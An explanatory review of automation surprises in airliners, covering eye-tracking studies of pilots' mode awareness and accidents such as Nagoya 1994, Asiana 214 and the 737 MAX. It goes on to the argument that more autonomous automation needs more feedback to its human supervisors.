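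Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that four of the 20 pilots made sure the aircraft was back in the path version before the descent point. Nine of the other 16 looked at the altitude label and did nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

This was an error of omission. The pilots had correctly entered the altitude that air traffic control gave them, and what happened next resulted from the automation's own logic.

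To avoid this kind of surprise, a pilot has to look at the label, register what it says, know what the mode does, work out what that means for the descent, and change the mode. An eye tracker records only the first step. Mumaw and Billman note that a pilot can look at a display while thinking about something else, or see a label without knowing how that version of the mode behaves. The nine pilots had already looked, so telling them to look more often would not have helped.

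Eye tracking can also make pilots seem less aware than they are, because people can notice some changes in their peripheral vision, especially movement such as a rapidly changing altitude. They are less likely to notice a small text label this way, but a pilot who never looked directly at one may still have noticed it.

A more recent experiment on the 737NG suggests that knowing where to look matters more than looking at one display as much as possible. Zaal and colleagues (2021) asked 19 first officers to monitor another pilot during descents and approaches, with tasks such as meeting restrictions along the route and extending the flaps on time. Those who succeeded shifted their attention to the display with the most relevant information for each task, while those who failed showed no clear shift. The experiment did not test whether the pilots noticed mode changes, but its results fit the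 finding that monitoring depends on understanding what the automation is about to do.

### From a missed label to a surprise

The three false labels on the 747 did not change how the aircraft flew, so ignoring them did no harm, and the aircraft's normal behaviour was good evidence that it was still in the right mode. These tests show that pilots do not examine labels closely. They are weaker evidence of whether pilots would miss a change that mattered, so the missed descent is the more useful result.

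In a 1995 simulator experiment that Rosenkrans cites, researchers caused vertical mode changes that pilots had not commanded. Eleven of the 12 pilots deviated significantly from the intended flight path, even though the annunciator showed each change normally.

Pilots have also reported such events from airline flights. In December 2007, a 737-700 captain was turning to an assigned heading when the aircraft hit another aircraft's wake turbulence. The automation switched from the mode that follows the selected heading to one that follows the pilot's movements of the control wheel. Neither pilot noticed until air traffic control corrected them, when they were about 70 degrees off course.

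The exact error rates from the simulators do not apply to everyday flying. The 20 pilots in the 737 trainer were volunteers, and Sarter and Woods chose the tasks because earlier pilots had struggled with similar ones. Even with a random sample of 20, the 16 wrong answers about the aborted takeoff would be compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 94%. In both that experiment and the 747 study, the second pilot worked for the researchers, so there was no ordinary colleague to catch a mistake. The 737-300 and 747-400 are also older designs, although the studies on the 737NG and A340 found the same general lack of attention to mode labels.

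Missed labels seldom lead to surprises, according to a rough calculation. The flights that Björklund and colleagues studied had about 35 mode changes each, and an average pilot did not look at about 14 of them. At that rate, a pilot who made 200 such flights a year would leave nearly 2,800 changes unchecked, yet the estimate from the Dutch survey was only about three surprises a year. The forced go-around at the end of each simulated flight probably added some mode changes, but not nearly enough to explain a gap of almost a thousand to one. Pilots presumably expected most of the changes they didn't check. But a pilot who is used to skipping the check may also skip it for the rare unexpected change.

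Woods and Sarter write that the consequences are usually mild partly because pilots and airlines find ways around the parts of the automation that cause trouble. In the 737 experiment, for example, researchers asked pilots to join a radio course soon after takeoff. Thirteen of the 14 experienced pilots chose a simple mode on the control panel, while five of the six trainees tried to use the flight management computer. The panel was quicker and let pilots keep their heads up near the ground. It also let the experienced pilots avoid the computer method, which half of them had difficulty with when they had to use it.

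## Accidents involving unexpected or hidden automation activity

Most surprises end with the crew correcting the flight path and continuing the flight. In a few accidents, the crew ran out of altitude before they understood what the automation was doing, or took over an aircraft that was already going out of control. Flight recorders show what the automation did in these cases, and voice recordings and interviews give some idea of what the crew believed.

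### Nagoya, 1994: pushing against the autopilot

On 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600, was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with the first officer flying by hand. At about 1,000 feet, according to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around switches on the throttles. The thrust increased and the aircraft rose above its glide path. The crew then switched on the autopilots while go-around mode was still active, and the first officer pushed the control wheel forward to bring the aircraft back down.

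Two sets of surfaces on the tail raise and lower an A300's nose. The elevators move when the pilot pushes or pulls the control wheel. The horizontal stabiliser, the much larger surface they are attached to, moves slowly to keep the aircraft in balance. Pushing the wheel moved the elevators to lower the nose but did not switch off the autopilot, which was still commanding a climb. The autopilot therefore moved the stabiliser the other way until it reached its full nose-up position.

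The crew continued the approach without realising how far out of balance the aircraft was. As it slowed, the alpha floor protection added thrust to prevent a stall, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over and decided to abandon the landing. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed. Only seven of the 271 people on board survived (US National Transportation Safety Board [NTSB], 1994).

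The voice recording shows that, within seconds of the go-around lever being triggered, the captain told the first officer that it had been triggered and said to disengage it. The annunciator also showed go-around mode. But Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) that neither pilot sufficiently understood the mode change or what would happen if they overrode the autopilot, partly because the descriptions in the Airbus manual were unclear.

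A warning about the stabiliser would therefore have helped more than a clearer mode label. The crew needed to know that the autopilot was trimming against them and that the stabiliser would soon reach its limit, but the commission found that nothing alerted them "directly and actively" to this. It recommended an alert for a stabiliser that was nearing an out-of-balance position or had been moving for too long. The NTSB wanted an alert whenever the stabiliser moved, whatever had commanded it.

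Airbus had already designed a remedy that did not depend on the crew noticing anything. This modification disconnected the autopilot if the pilot pushed or pulled the control column hard enough in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus had recommended the change but had not made it mandatory, and China Airlines had not installed it on this aircraft. After the accident, regulators in several countries required it.

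### Schiphol and San Francisco: waiting for thrust

The next two accidents involved autothrottles that had stopped controlling the aircraft's speed while the crew expected them to keep doing so.

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, was approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on autopilot. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The left one gave a height of minus 8 feet when the aircraft was still at nearly 2,000 feet. The autothrottle relied on that altimeter, so it closed the throttles as it normally would just before touchdown. The autopilot used the other altimeter, which was working, and kept raising the nose to stay on the glide path as the speed fell.

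According to the Dutch Safety Board's 2010 report, idle thrust looked normal at first because the aircraft had joined the approach late and above the glide path, and needed to slow down and descend. The crew apparently expected the autothrottle to add thrust once the speed had dropped to the selected 144 knots. The annunciator showed "RETARD", which can also appear during an ordinary idle descent.

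The speed kept falling until the stall warning went off at about 460 feet. The first officer began pushing the throttles forward, but the captain then took control. The autothrottle was still on and pulled the throttles back to idle. By the time the crew applied full thrust, the aircraft was too low to recover. Nine of the 135 people on board died.

Here, it would have helped the crew to know what condition would end idle thrust. While the aircraft is slowing down, an autothrottle set to hold idle until 144 knots behaves the same as one set to hold idle until landing. A display that distinguished the two could have alerted the crew before the speed became dangerous. The captain's display showed the false height, but to use that information the crew also had to know that the autothrottle depended on that altimeter.

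Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, was too high on its approach to San Francisco on 6 July 2013. The captain flying it was new to the 777 and sat beside an instructor. To descend faster, the captain selected a mode called flight level change. But the selected altitude was 3,000 feet, set in case the crew had to abandon the landing, so the automation started a climb. The captain switched off the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle.

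This put the autothrottle into a mode labelled "HOLD", in which it leaves the throttles where the pilot has put them. The captain believed it would still keep the aircraft from getting too slow, as it does in many other situations. The target speed was 137 knots, but the aircraft slowed to about 103 before its tail struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

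In its 2014 report, the NTSB blamed the crew's handling of the descent and their failure to monitor the airspeed. The contributing factors it listed included the automation's complexity and inadequate descriptions of it in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training. The annunciator had correctly displayed "HOLD", but a pilot could easily take that to mean the system was holding the speed. A plain statement that the autothrottle would not add thrust would have directly contradicted the captain's belief. The aircraft's low-speed alert sounded only about 11 seconds before impact. The NTSB recommended developing an alert that would take the situation into account and warn crews earlier.

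### Two cases of silent compensation

An autopilot can also hide a problem by compensating for it. On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP, was cruising at 41,000 feet about 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco when its outer right engine stopped responding to the throttle. About a minute and a half later, the engine flamed out. The other three engines pushed the aircraft's nose to the right, and the autopilot turned the control wheel to the left to keep the wings level. The autopilot could not use the rudder, the surface on the tail fin that pilots normally use to counter uneven thrust.

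The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs what followed from the flight recorder:

| Time | Control wheel | Bank | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | About 7° left | About 2° left | The engine is not responding normally |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | About 3° left | The engine has flamed out |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left | About 3° left | The autopilot reaches its limit |
| 10:13:58 | About 22.9° left | Level | The aircraft is rolling slowly to the right |
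| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | 23° right | The aircraft is descending |
| 10:14:50 | About 20° left | 64° right | The captain disconnects the autopilot |

The captain knew about the engine but was concentrating on the falling airspeed. The captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, apparently without realising how steeply the aircraft was banked. Over the next few seconds, the control wheel returned to the centre, removing the autopilot's correction. The aircraft rolled onto its back and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. In cloud, the crew lost their sense of which way was up, and they regained control at about 9,500 feet. The aircraft was badly damaged, but everyone survived, though two people were seriously injured.

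This was a late and abrupt handover. While the autopilot kept control, the main attitude display showed nearly level wings and the heading barely changed. The NTSB concluded that, apart from the airspeed, only the turned control wheel showed that the situation was getting worse. Pilots do not normally scan the wheel, and the captain's hands were not on it.

A warning that the autopilot was using most of its available control could have come much earlier. If it had gone off when the wheel reached about 20 degrees, the crew would have had about 33 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit, and 100 seconds before the captain disconnected it. The most useful warning would also have included a prediction that the aircraft would start rolling to the right unless someone applied rudder.

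But this explains only part of the accident. By 10:14:33, the attitude display was showing a 23-degree bank right beside the airspeed indicator, but the captain did not notice it. The captain's training manual also said to apply rudder and disconnect the autopilot after an engine failure. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and failure to monitor the instruments, and that over-reliance on the autopilot contributed.

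The University of Bielefeld's *A 1985 B747 Incident* puts more weight on the decision to cruise at an altitude that the aircraft could not maintain after losing an engine. The NTSB's figures support this. At the aircraft's weight, the long-range cruise altitude on three engines was 37,000 feet, 4,000 feet below where it was flying.

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, used the accident to argue that poor feedback, rather than automation itself, was to blame. He wrote that once the autopilot had reached its limit, the crew did not have enough time to find the cause and act. The NTSB said they had more than enough time, but it was counting from when the engine first lost thrust, which gave the crew more than three minutes. Only 67 seconds passed between the autopilot reaching its limit and the captain disconnecting it. Earlier feedback would have helped by letting the crew use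 more of the three minutes.

Norman compared this with a fuel leak that a crew reported to NASA in February 1987. Soon after their three-engine aircraft levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer noticed that the number 3 tank was losing fuel, although all the engines were drawing from number 2. The captain sent the second officer to look at the wing from the cabin, then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. The autopilot had been compensating for the uneven weight.

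The captain asked the first officer to disconnect the autopilot, and the aircraft began to roll, which confirmed the imbalance, by then about 2,000 pounds. This handover was much safer because the crew already suspected a problem and were ready for the roll. But the warning came from a fuel gauge and an attentive colleague, and none of the three had noticed the slowly turning wheel before that. Norman suggested that an autopilot could alert the crew when it was compensating more than usual.

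### The 737 MAX: a system the pilots had not been told about

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX to lower the nose if it rose too far in certain conditions. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser without any command from the pilots. It activated based on readings from one angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals or training.

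On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain used the electric trim switches on the control wheel to bring it back up, but MCAS could start again five seconds after he stopped. He did this more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

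The pilots could see the trim wheels beside their seats turning and feel the nose getting heavy. They also received a continuous stall warning and messages that their speed and altitude readings disagreed. No display identified MCAS, showed that it was responding to one sensor, or warned that it would act again. An alert should have appeared when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it did not work on about 80% of the 737 MAX fleet. Boeing knew this before the accident, but the FAA learned of it only afterwards.

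Advance notice of the system's next action could have made a large difference here. A message such as "automatic nose-down trim will resume in five seconds" would have shown the crew that the system would keep activating, and that they needed to disable it instead of correcting each movement. A crew could find the remedy without such a message, but doing so was much harder than it needed to be. When the same aircraft developed the same fault on its previous flight, the crew, who had an extra pilot in the cockpit, eventually switched off the electric trim and completed the flight without knowing that MCAS existed.

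On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, again because of false readings from one sensor. By then, Boeing and the FAA had told airlines about the problem and how to respond. The crew switched off the electric trim, which stopped MCAS, and tried to turn the trim wheel by hand. But the aircraft was flying so fast that air forces on the tail made the wheel too hard to move. When the crew turned the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

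Better feedback might have helped this crew act before the aircraft was going so fast, but it could not have made the trim wheel easier to turn. Once the crew had identified the problem, they mainly lacked directability, because the only way to restore the powerful electric trim also restored MCAS.

### "Wrong, strong, and silent"

Sidney Dekker and David Woods described the MAX accidents in 2024 in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, in an article called "Wrong, Strong, and Silent". Each word refers to a different property:

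- **Wrong:** the automation's model of the world does not match the real situation. Its actions would be right if the model were true.
- **Strong:** people have given it enough authority for its mistakes to matter.
- **Silent:** it has low observability.

They add that such automation is often difficult to redirect. The idea that a machine can do the right thing for a situation it is not in goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned about literal-minded machines in 1950. MCAS could not tell a faulty sensor from a dangerously high nose, so it responded to an emergency that did not exist.

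The description also fits Flight 1951, where the autothrottle acted as if the aircraft were about to land. It fits some of the other accidents less well. At Nagoya, the autopilot had accurate information about the aircraft, but its goal differed from the pilots'. On the 747, the autopilot was making a reasonable correction but was too weak to sustain it. The Asiana autothrottle caused trouble by staying inactive. All of these systems were silent in Dekker and Woods's sense, because it was difficult to see what they would do next.

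### A re-analysis of eighteen cases

These accidents are well known partly because they support particular arguments about automation. In a broader study, Rayo and colleagues (2025) re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents to examine how the automation had contributed to, hindered or helped with each one. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) described the study's method as "automation centered process tracing".

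This study used process tracing, which reconstructs an event step by step. It followed the automation through each event, whereas ordinary accident investigations often concentrate on the crew's decisions. It examined how mismatches between the people, the machines and the actual situation developed and were resolved.

The findings on the automation's configuration are the most relevant to surprises. Changes could be hidden from crews or poorly communicated, and it could be unclear which person or system had authority over which functions of the aircraft. Difficulty managing the configuration could then lead to transfers of control that were "bumpy, large, and late", as in the 747 upset. Unclear authority can lead to a pilot and an autopilot moving different parts of the same tail, as happened at Nagoya.

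The study also found that one automated system could hide another's faulty behaviour, or compensate for it until the aircraft reached an unusual state that was harder to recover from. Systems meant to deal with failures could also fail or give false alerts, and too many alerts could make it harder for the crew to notice the one they needed. These findings complicate the case for feedback, because a new warning is another piece of automation that can be wrong.

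Crews were central to resolving the problems, usually by reconfiguring the automation. This is a reason to design for directability as well as observability. In *Crew Awareness of & Authority Over Systems Affecting Flight Path & Energy* (2025), the airline pilots' federation IFALPA similarly calls for clear indications and for pilots to be able to override or disengage such systems instantly. The accidents at Nagoya and in Ethiopia give the demand some support, though pilots also have an obvious interest in keeping that authority.

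Eighteen selected cases can reveal a mechanism that designers had overlooked, but not how often it occurs.

### Training, sensors, companies and crews

Weak feedback has several rivals as an explanation. One way to compare them is to ask which accidents each change could have prevented.

**Sensor design** explains the MAX accidents better than it explains the others. If MCAS had compared both angle-of-attack sensors and stayed off when they disagreed, neither crew would have had to diagnose anything. Boeing's redesign did this, and also limited how often and how strongly MCAS could act. Comparing the radio altimeters could have prevented the early loss of thrust at Schiphol. But a faulty sensor does not explain the accidents at Nagoya and San Francisco or the 747 upset.

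Training could have helped in all of these accidents, since each crew had some gap in knowledge or did not use what they had learned. But the 747 captain's experience is a reason not to rely on training too much. The captain had handled engine failures on 11 simulator flights during initial training, but had never had one in the air. After Nagoya, the Japanese commission recommended more training but concluded that there was a limit to how well routine training could prepare crews for rare situations under stress. It asked for a review of the automation's functions, mode displays and warnings that took this limit into account.

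Company decisions explain why some known weaknesses remained in service. Airbus did not make its autopilot modification mandatory, and China Airlines did not install it promptly. Boeing left MCAS out of the manuals and treated its dependence on one sensor as acceptable. A Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS. These decisions also partly explain the poor feedback, because companies decide what pilots see and learn.

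Crew error is hard to dismiss as a factor in these accidents. The Turkish Airlines crew continued an approach that their airline's rules required them to abandon. The Asiana crew did not keep watching the airspeed, which was displayed correctly throughout. On Ethiopian Flight 302, the thrust stayed near its takeoff setting, which made the trim problem worse. The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, both objected that Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's performance in their final report, which put much more emphasis on MCAS.

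Identifying an error does not explain why it happened. A crew may fail to watch the airspeed because they are distracted, tired or badly trained, or because they believe the automation is controlling it. In the last case, the error is partly a result of poor feedback.

The case for feedback therefore seems strongest for Asiana and the 747, because both crews had working sensors and enough control to recover if they had understood the situation sooner. The case is also strong for Lion Air, although removing the dependence on one sensor would have been more reliable. At Nagoya, an autopilot that disconnected when the pilot pushed against it would probably have prevented the accident even if the crew had remained confused. Earlier feedback could have given the Ethiopian crew more time, but they also needed a usable way to control the tail.

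### Can automation fail while working as designed?

The MCAS software and the Asiana autothrottle both did what they were programmed to do with the data they received, so it is awkward to say that either one failed in the usual sense of breaking.

The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a debate about automation failures in 2024. Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson proposed a classification that went beyond broken components to include automation that works as intended in conditions it was not designed for, and breakdowns caused by hidden modes. Fifteen commentaries responded to the proposal or discussed related questions.

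A group led by René van Paassen argued that operators care mainly about what the automation does for them. If they lose its help or it behaves wrongly, they will regard that as a failure, whatever the cause. Dekker and Woods objected to defining "the automation" too narrowly. Someone who counts only the MCAS software can say that it worked, but the system also included the sensor, the alerts and the means of supervising it.

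Randall Mumaw, who had worked on the 747 eye-tracking study, preferred a different term in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024). Mumaw argued that the main job of human factors is to specify how the interface conveys the automation's state and behaviour, including when the automation "performs as designed" but a safety event still occurs.

Mumaw's term works well for the Asiana accident, where the display showed the autothrottle's state but not its consequences. It is too narrow for the 737 MAX accidents, because MCAS would still have acted on one bad sensor even with a perfect display. The broader definitions are too inclusive, because if every bad outcome counts as an automation failure, engineers can't use the term to identify what to fix.

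The dispute is partly about vocabulary, but the choice of words affects how reliability is measured. A reliability figure that counts only broken parts would leave out the Nagoya and Asiana accidents. Regulators could conclude that a system was very reliable even though it kept surprising pilots. It would be more useful to record separately whether a component broke, whether the design suited the situation, and whether the crew could tell what would happen next.

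### The limits of accident evidence

Investigators can establish that a label was on the display, but usually not that a pilot read it. The 747's voice recorder kept only the last 30 minutes, so it had recorded over the upset by the time the aircraft landed. The NTSB had to rely on the crew's memories of what they had noticed. Some of those memories were wrong. The crew said their attitude displays had failed, but the investigation found no evidence of this. The pilots died in the Nagoya and Schiphol accidents and in both MAX accidents, so investigators could not interview them.

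Investigators also cannot rerun an accident with a better display, so even when they establish that the aircraft gave no warning, the claim that a warning would have saved it is a prediction. The prediction is plausible when the crew had time and lacked one clear piece of information, but a busy or frightened crew can miss a warning too. The 747 captain, for example, missed a steep bank shown on the main flight display.

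Accident reports also leave out the flights on which the same feedback was good enough. Two earlier crews had the same engine trouble on that 747, restarted the engine at a lower altitude and continued safely. Accidents alone cannot show how much a display changes the odds of recovery.

Perez Gago's MIT thesis (2025) offers a partial comparison. It examined how pilots responded to system failures described in final investigation reports from 2000 to 2024. Pilots were more likely to respond appropriately to an electrical or hydraulic failure when the first sign was a message from the crew alerting system. Such messages did not substantially improve their response to failures of the autoflight system, the instruments and navigation, or the fuel system.

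This suggests that more warnings would not be enough. Perez Gago linked the difficulty to the complexity of the autoflight and navigation systems, which made it hard for crews to understand a failure and predict what would happen next. A failure message may be all a pilot needs when a hydraulic pump stops, but it is less useful when the pilot has to work out which other systems were using the faulty data. However, the comparison shows only a correlation, and the failures that produced messages may have differed in other ways from those that did not.

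Controlled experiments can test such predictions by giving some crews a new display and others the old one, but they have to reproduce the relevant kind of problem. One commentary in the 2024 debate reviewed experiments on automated driving and found only two that used what Skraaning and Jamieson called systemic failures, a category that includes automation working as intended outside the conditions it was designed for.

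## Why greater autonomy calls for more feedback

Woods and Sarter drew a general rule for designers from the surprises they had studied. When a machine gains autonomy, authority or complexity, its designers must also make it more observable, with feedback that shows the current situation, what the machine is doing and how both may develop. Otherwise, they wrote, the added autonomy and authority lead to automation surprises. Woods and the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel stated the rule more broadly in a 2006 book. According to *Automation Links* (2025), a reader's notes on the book, any increase in autonomy requires more observability and feedback, especially about what the machine will do next.

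The word "any" makes this a strong claim. Woods and Sarter's evidence came from airliners in which autonomy, authority and complexity had all increased together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. The claim therefore rests partly on reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. A supervisor can prepare for a machine's next step, redirect it or catch an error in it only by knowing about the step early enough.
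2. People who command every step know what comes next because they choose it.
3. A machine that chooses its own steps takes this knowledge away.
4. The supervisor still has to step in sometimes.
5. Training and simple design cannot replace all of the missing knowledge.
6. The machine must therefore provide the rest, as feedback about future activity.

People sometimes choose an action without knowing its effect. The captain in the simulator turned the wheel without knowing that this would cancel the level-off. But a pilot who has just given a command at least knows that something is about to change, and has a reason to check.

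Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, separate two meanings of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is how well a machine works without help, and self-directedness is how free it is from outside control. The argument for feedback depends on self-directedness, because people can easily predict a machine that needs no help if it always follows the same sequence, but not if it chooses among several, however well it carries them out.

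Authority matters for a different reason. The more authority automation has, the more harm can result when people do not know what it will do next. A wrong turn by an autopilot can kill people. A robot vacuum cleaner chooses its own path, but its owner does not need a forecast of each turn, because a wrong turn does little harm.

The upper levels of a well-known scale of automation reduce feedback as autonomy increases, contrary to Woods and Sarter's rule. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated underwater robots, described the scale in 1978 as ten ways of dividing decisions between a person and a computer. In the simplified version that Johnson and colleagues reproduce, the computer at level 7 acts and then always informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, at level 9 only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

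Sheridan and Verplank meant their levels of automation to describe a designer's options. They expected that as computers took over some human functions, demands on the remaining human functions would grow, so the need for better interaction between people and computers would "increase, not diminish".

### The autopilot and the first officer

Norman used a thought experiment to separate the effect of handing over control from the effect of losing feedback. In it, a captain hands control either to the autopilot or to a first officer who flies by hand. In both cases the captain has stopped flying and has, in effect, automated the job.

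Suppose an engine gradually loses power or fuel leaks from one wing, as in the two incidents Norman discussed. The autopilot turns the control wheel a little further to keep the aircraft level, and the crew will notice only by chance. A first officer would make the same correction, but would probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more," and wonder aloud why. The remark helps even if the first officer does not know the cause. In the real fuel leak, the second officer mentioned an odd gauge reading without understanding it, and that was enough to make the captain investigate.

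The captain has given up control in both versions, so Norman concluded that the harm comes from the missing remarks. He supported this with an accident that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod, Massachusetts. The captain died, possibly of a heart attack before the crash. He had not replied when the first officer said that the approach was too low, but he rarely replied to such calls, so his silence did not seem unusual. When United Airlines had captains pretend to be subtly incapacitated in a simulator, 25% of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. The other pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise the problem and correct it.

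These cases also weaken the thought experiment, because they show that human colleagues do not always speak up or respond. Norman imagined a good first officer, so the comparison is a useful picture of good feedback but does not show that an average colleague would do better than an autopilot. Norman planned to run the two versions as a formal experiment.

Deciding what is worth reporting also takes judgement. Norman thought any competent programmer could make an autopilot report that it was correcting more than usual, or that a tank was losing fuel unexpectedly. But he wrote in 1989 that nobody knew how to build one that would detect the next anomaly, in some other system, and report it without becoming a "back-seat driver".

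His explanation was that designers left feedback out because the automation itself does not need it. An autopilot can keep the wings level whether or not anyone knows how hard it is working, so a designer whose task is to make it do that can finish without adding feedback.

### Partners who can predict each other

Norman's captain and first officer are engaged in what Klein, Feltovich and colleagues call "joint activity" in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004). People take part in a joint activity when they intend to work together and what each does depends on what the others do, as when two musicians play a duet, but not when they play the same piece in different rooms.

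In one example, Alice and Bob are driving home from a party in separate cars, and Bob follows Alice because he does not know the way. If Alice has agreed to lead him, she drives more slowly, stops at red lights and avoids complicated short cuts. But if Bob is not sure that she has agreed, a few turns down side streets may convince him that she is lost, and he may stop following her. He needs to know something about her plan to make sense of her turns.

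Klein and colleagues identify three requirements for this kind of coordination. Partners must be able to predict each other's actions reasonably well and to redirect each other. They also need common ground, meaning shared knowledge and assumptions that they keep checking and repairing. All of this depends on an agreement, usually unspoken, to keep coordinating. Someone who intends to drop out, for example, has to tell the others.

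When people share expectations, even inaction is informative. If a colleague normally mentions problems, silence suggests that there aren't any. An autopilot's silence is less reassuring, because the autopilot may be just as quiet when it is close to its limits.

Autonomy makes a machine's behavior harder to predict. People often predict a partner by imagining what they would do themselves, but this can fail badly with a machine. Klein and colleagues cite a simulator study by Sarter and Woods in which a change of runway deleted altitude restrictions that still applied. A human colleague would have kept them, and the only sign of the deletion was that two indications disappeared from the displays. Only two of the 18 experienced pilots caught the problem in time. Four never noticed or understood the deletion, and the other 12 could not recover before the aircraft violated the restrictions.

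The AI researcher William Clancey criticized the comparison with human teams, arguing that machines cannot truly collaborate because they have no projects of their own. Klein and colleagues accepted that no existing or foreseeable machine could take on the full agreement that human partners make.

The case for feedback holds even if machines are not teammates. Bob could also get home by following a bus if he knew its route, because he could predict every turn even though the driver had no agreement with him. If the driver could choose a new route at each junction, Bob would need to see the turn signals early enough to follow.

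### Putting a number on the uncertainty

Information theory offers a simple measure of how much a supervisor does not know about the next step. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If the possible next modes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty is:

**H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)**

The probabilities below are invented for illustration and do not come from any study.

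| What the supervisor has | Chances of the possible next modes | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2 bits |
| Training on which mode usually comes next | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 1.36 bits |
| A simpler machine with two of the modes removed | 50%, 50% | 1 bit |
| A display that rules out two modes and shows which of the others is likely | 90%, 10% | 0.47 bits |

With four equally likely modes, the supervisor would need two yes-or-no answers to know which comes next. The display removes about three-quarters of this uncertainty. It removes the most in this example only because of the chosen probabilities, and a machine with just one possible next mode would leave none. Training, simplification and displays all reduce uncertainty about the next mode, so designers can combine them or use one to make up for another.

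The calculation leaves out timing and reading effort. A display that takes 20 seconds to interpret can score the same as one that takes half a second, and a forecast that appears a minute before a change can score the same as one that appears as the change happens. The calculation also leaves out consequences, so a missed level-off counts no more than a harmless change of label.

A more serious limitation is that the formula measures how unsure people are, and coordination surprises often happen to people who feel sure. The captain in the simulator seems to have had little doubt that the aircraft would level off, so there was little uncertainty for feedback to remove. Another formula, −log₂ p, measures how surprising an event is to someone who expected it with probability p. If the captain had thought there was a 1% chance of missing the altitude, the miss would have carried 6.6 bits of surprise,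 compared with 2 bits for any outcome among four equally likely modes. Feedback therefore has to reach people who aren't looking for it because they think they already know what the automation will do.

### If the automation is reliable

Watching a machine closely seems wasteful if it rarely needs help. Norman agreed that, in the extreme case, equipment that never failed and could handle every situation would need no operator and therefore wouldn't have to give one feedback. Even when equipment falls short of that, supervisors have to step in less often as it becomes more reliable.

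People may intervene less often when automation is more autonomous, but they may need just as much information when they do. They may also be less ready to use it, since Norman notes that relying on automation can weaken manual skills. He also says automation tends to help least when the workload is highest, which he calls an "irony" of automation, following the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Automation can surprise people even when its parts rarely fail, as the autothrottle surprised the Asiana crew while working as designed.

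When better machines free up operators' attention, organisations tend to give those operators more to do. Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, calls this the "law of stretched systems", under which people exploit any improvement to work faster or more intensively. He quotes a study of the Gulf War that found that equipment meant to ease operators' burden almost always led to greater demands on them. By the same logic, a supervisor who no longer has to watch one machine closely may soon be responsible for four. Woods bases the law on patterns across case studies and does not estimate how often it holds.

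Reliability is a good reason not to require constant monitoring. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a proposal for air traffic management, describes automation that brings a person in as it becomes less able to work alone. The automation would adjust the timing of its information to the situation but keep the level of information constant, so that people would know what to expect. This is meant to reduce stressful, unexpected handovers and the monitoring that people do to avoid them. However, the automation has to detect that it needs help, and neither MCAS nor the autothrottle at Schiphol could detect that its sensor was wrong.

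### Simpler machines and better training

Simplifying a machine can be better than explaining it, because operators don't need a display to warn them of a surprise that can't happen. For example, Rushby removed the missed level-off from his model of the MD-88 logic by changing how the altitude capture worked.

Woods and Sarter agree that simplification is important, and give very high priority to simplifying indirect mode changes. They also explain that simplification is difficult because manufacturers gradually add features for different customers, without anyone deciding to make the whole system complex. Airlines then use different modes and disagree about which are "basic", so it is hard to say which ones a manufacturer could remove.

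Simplifying automation can remove useful features such as altitude capture, which helps pilots only because it starts by itself. Some uncertainty also comes from outside the machine. Even an autopilot with a single mode could reach the limit of its control as ice builds up on a wing.

Klein and colleagues describe a compromise in which people set limits on what a software agent may do and separate software enforces them, so even a faulty agent cannot exempt itself. The agent keeps some freedom, but people have fewer possibilities to consider.

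Norman thought that automation had reached an awkward intermediate level of intelligence. It could take over people's work, but it could not handle every abnormality or keep people properly informed. He therefore argued that designers should make it "less intelligent or more so".

Woods and Sarter's rule allows for either a less or a more intelligent autopilot. A less intelligent one leaves more of the steps to the pilot, who then knows about them, while a more intelligent one could keep its autonomy and report its own difficulties. Norman leaned towards greater intelligence, concluding that the real problem was that automation was not powerful enough. But a system that monitors an autopilot is one more system for the crew to understand. In his 2025 slides on the eighteen aviation cases, Woods wrote that having people monitor automation that is itself monitoring automation "creates new observability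 demands".

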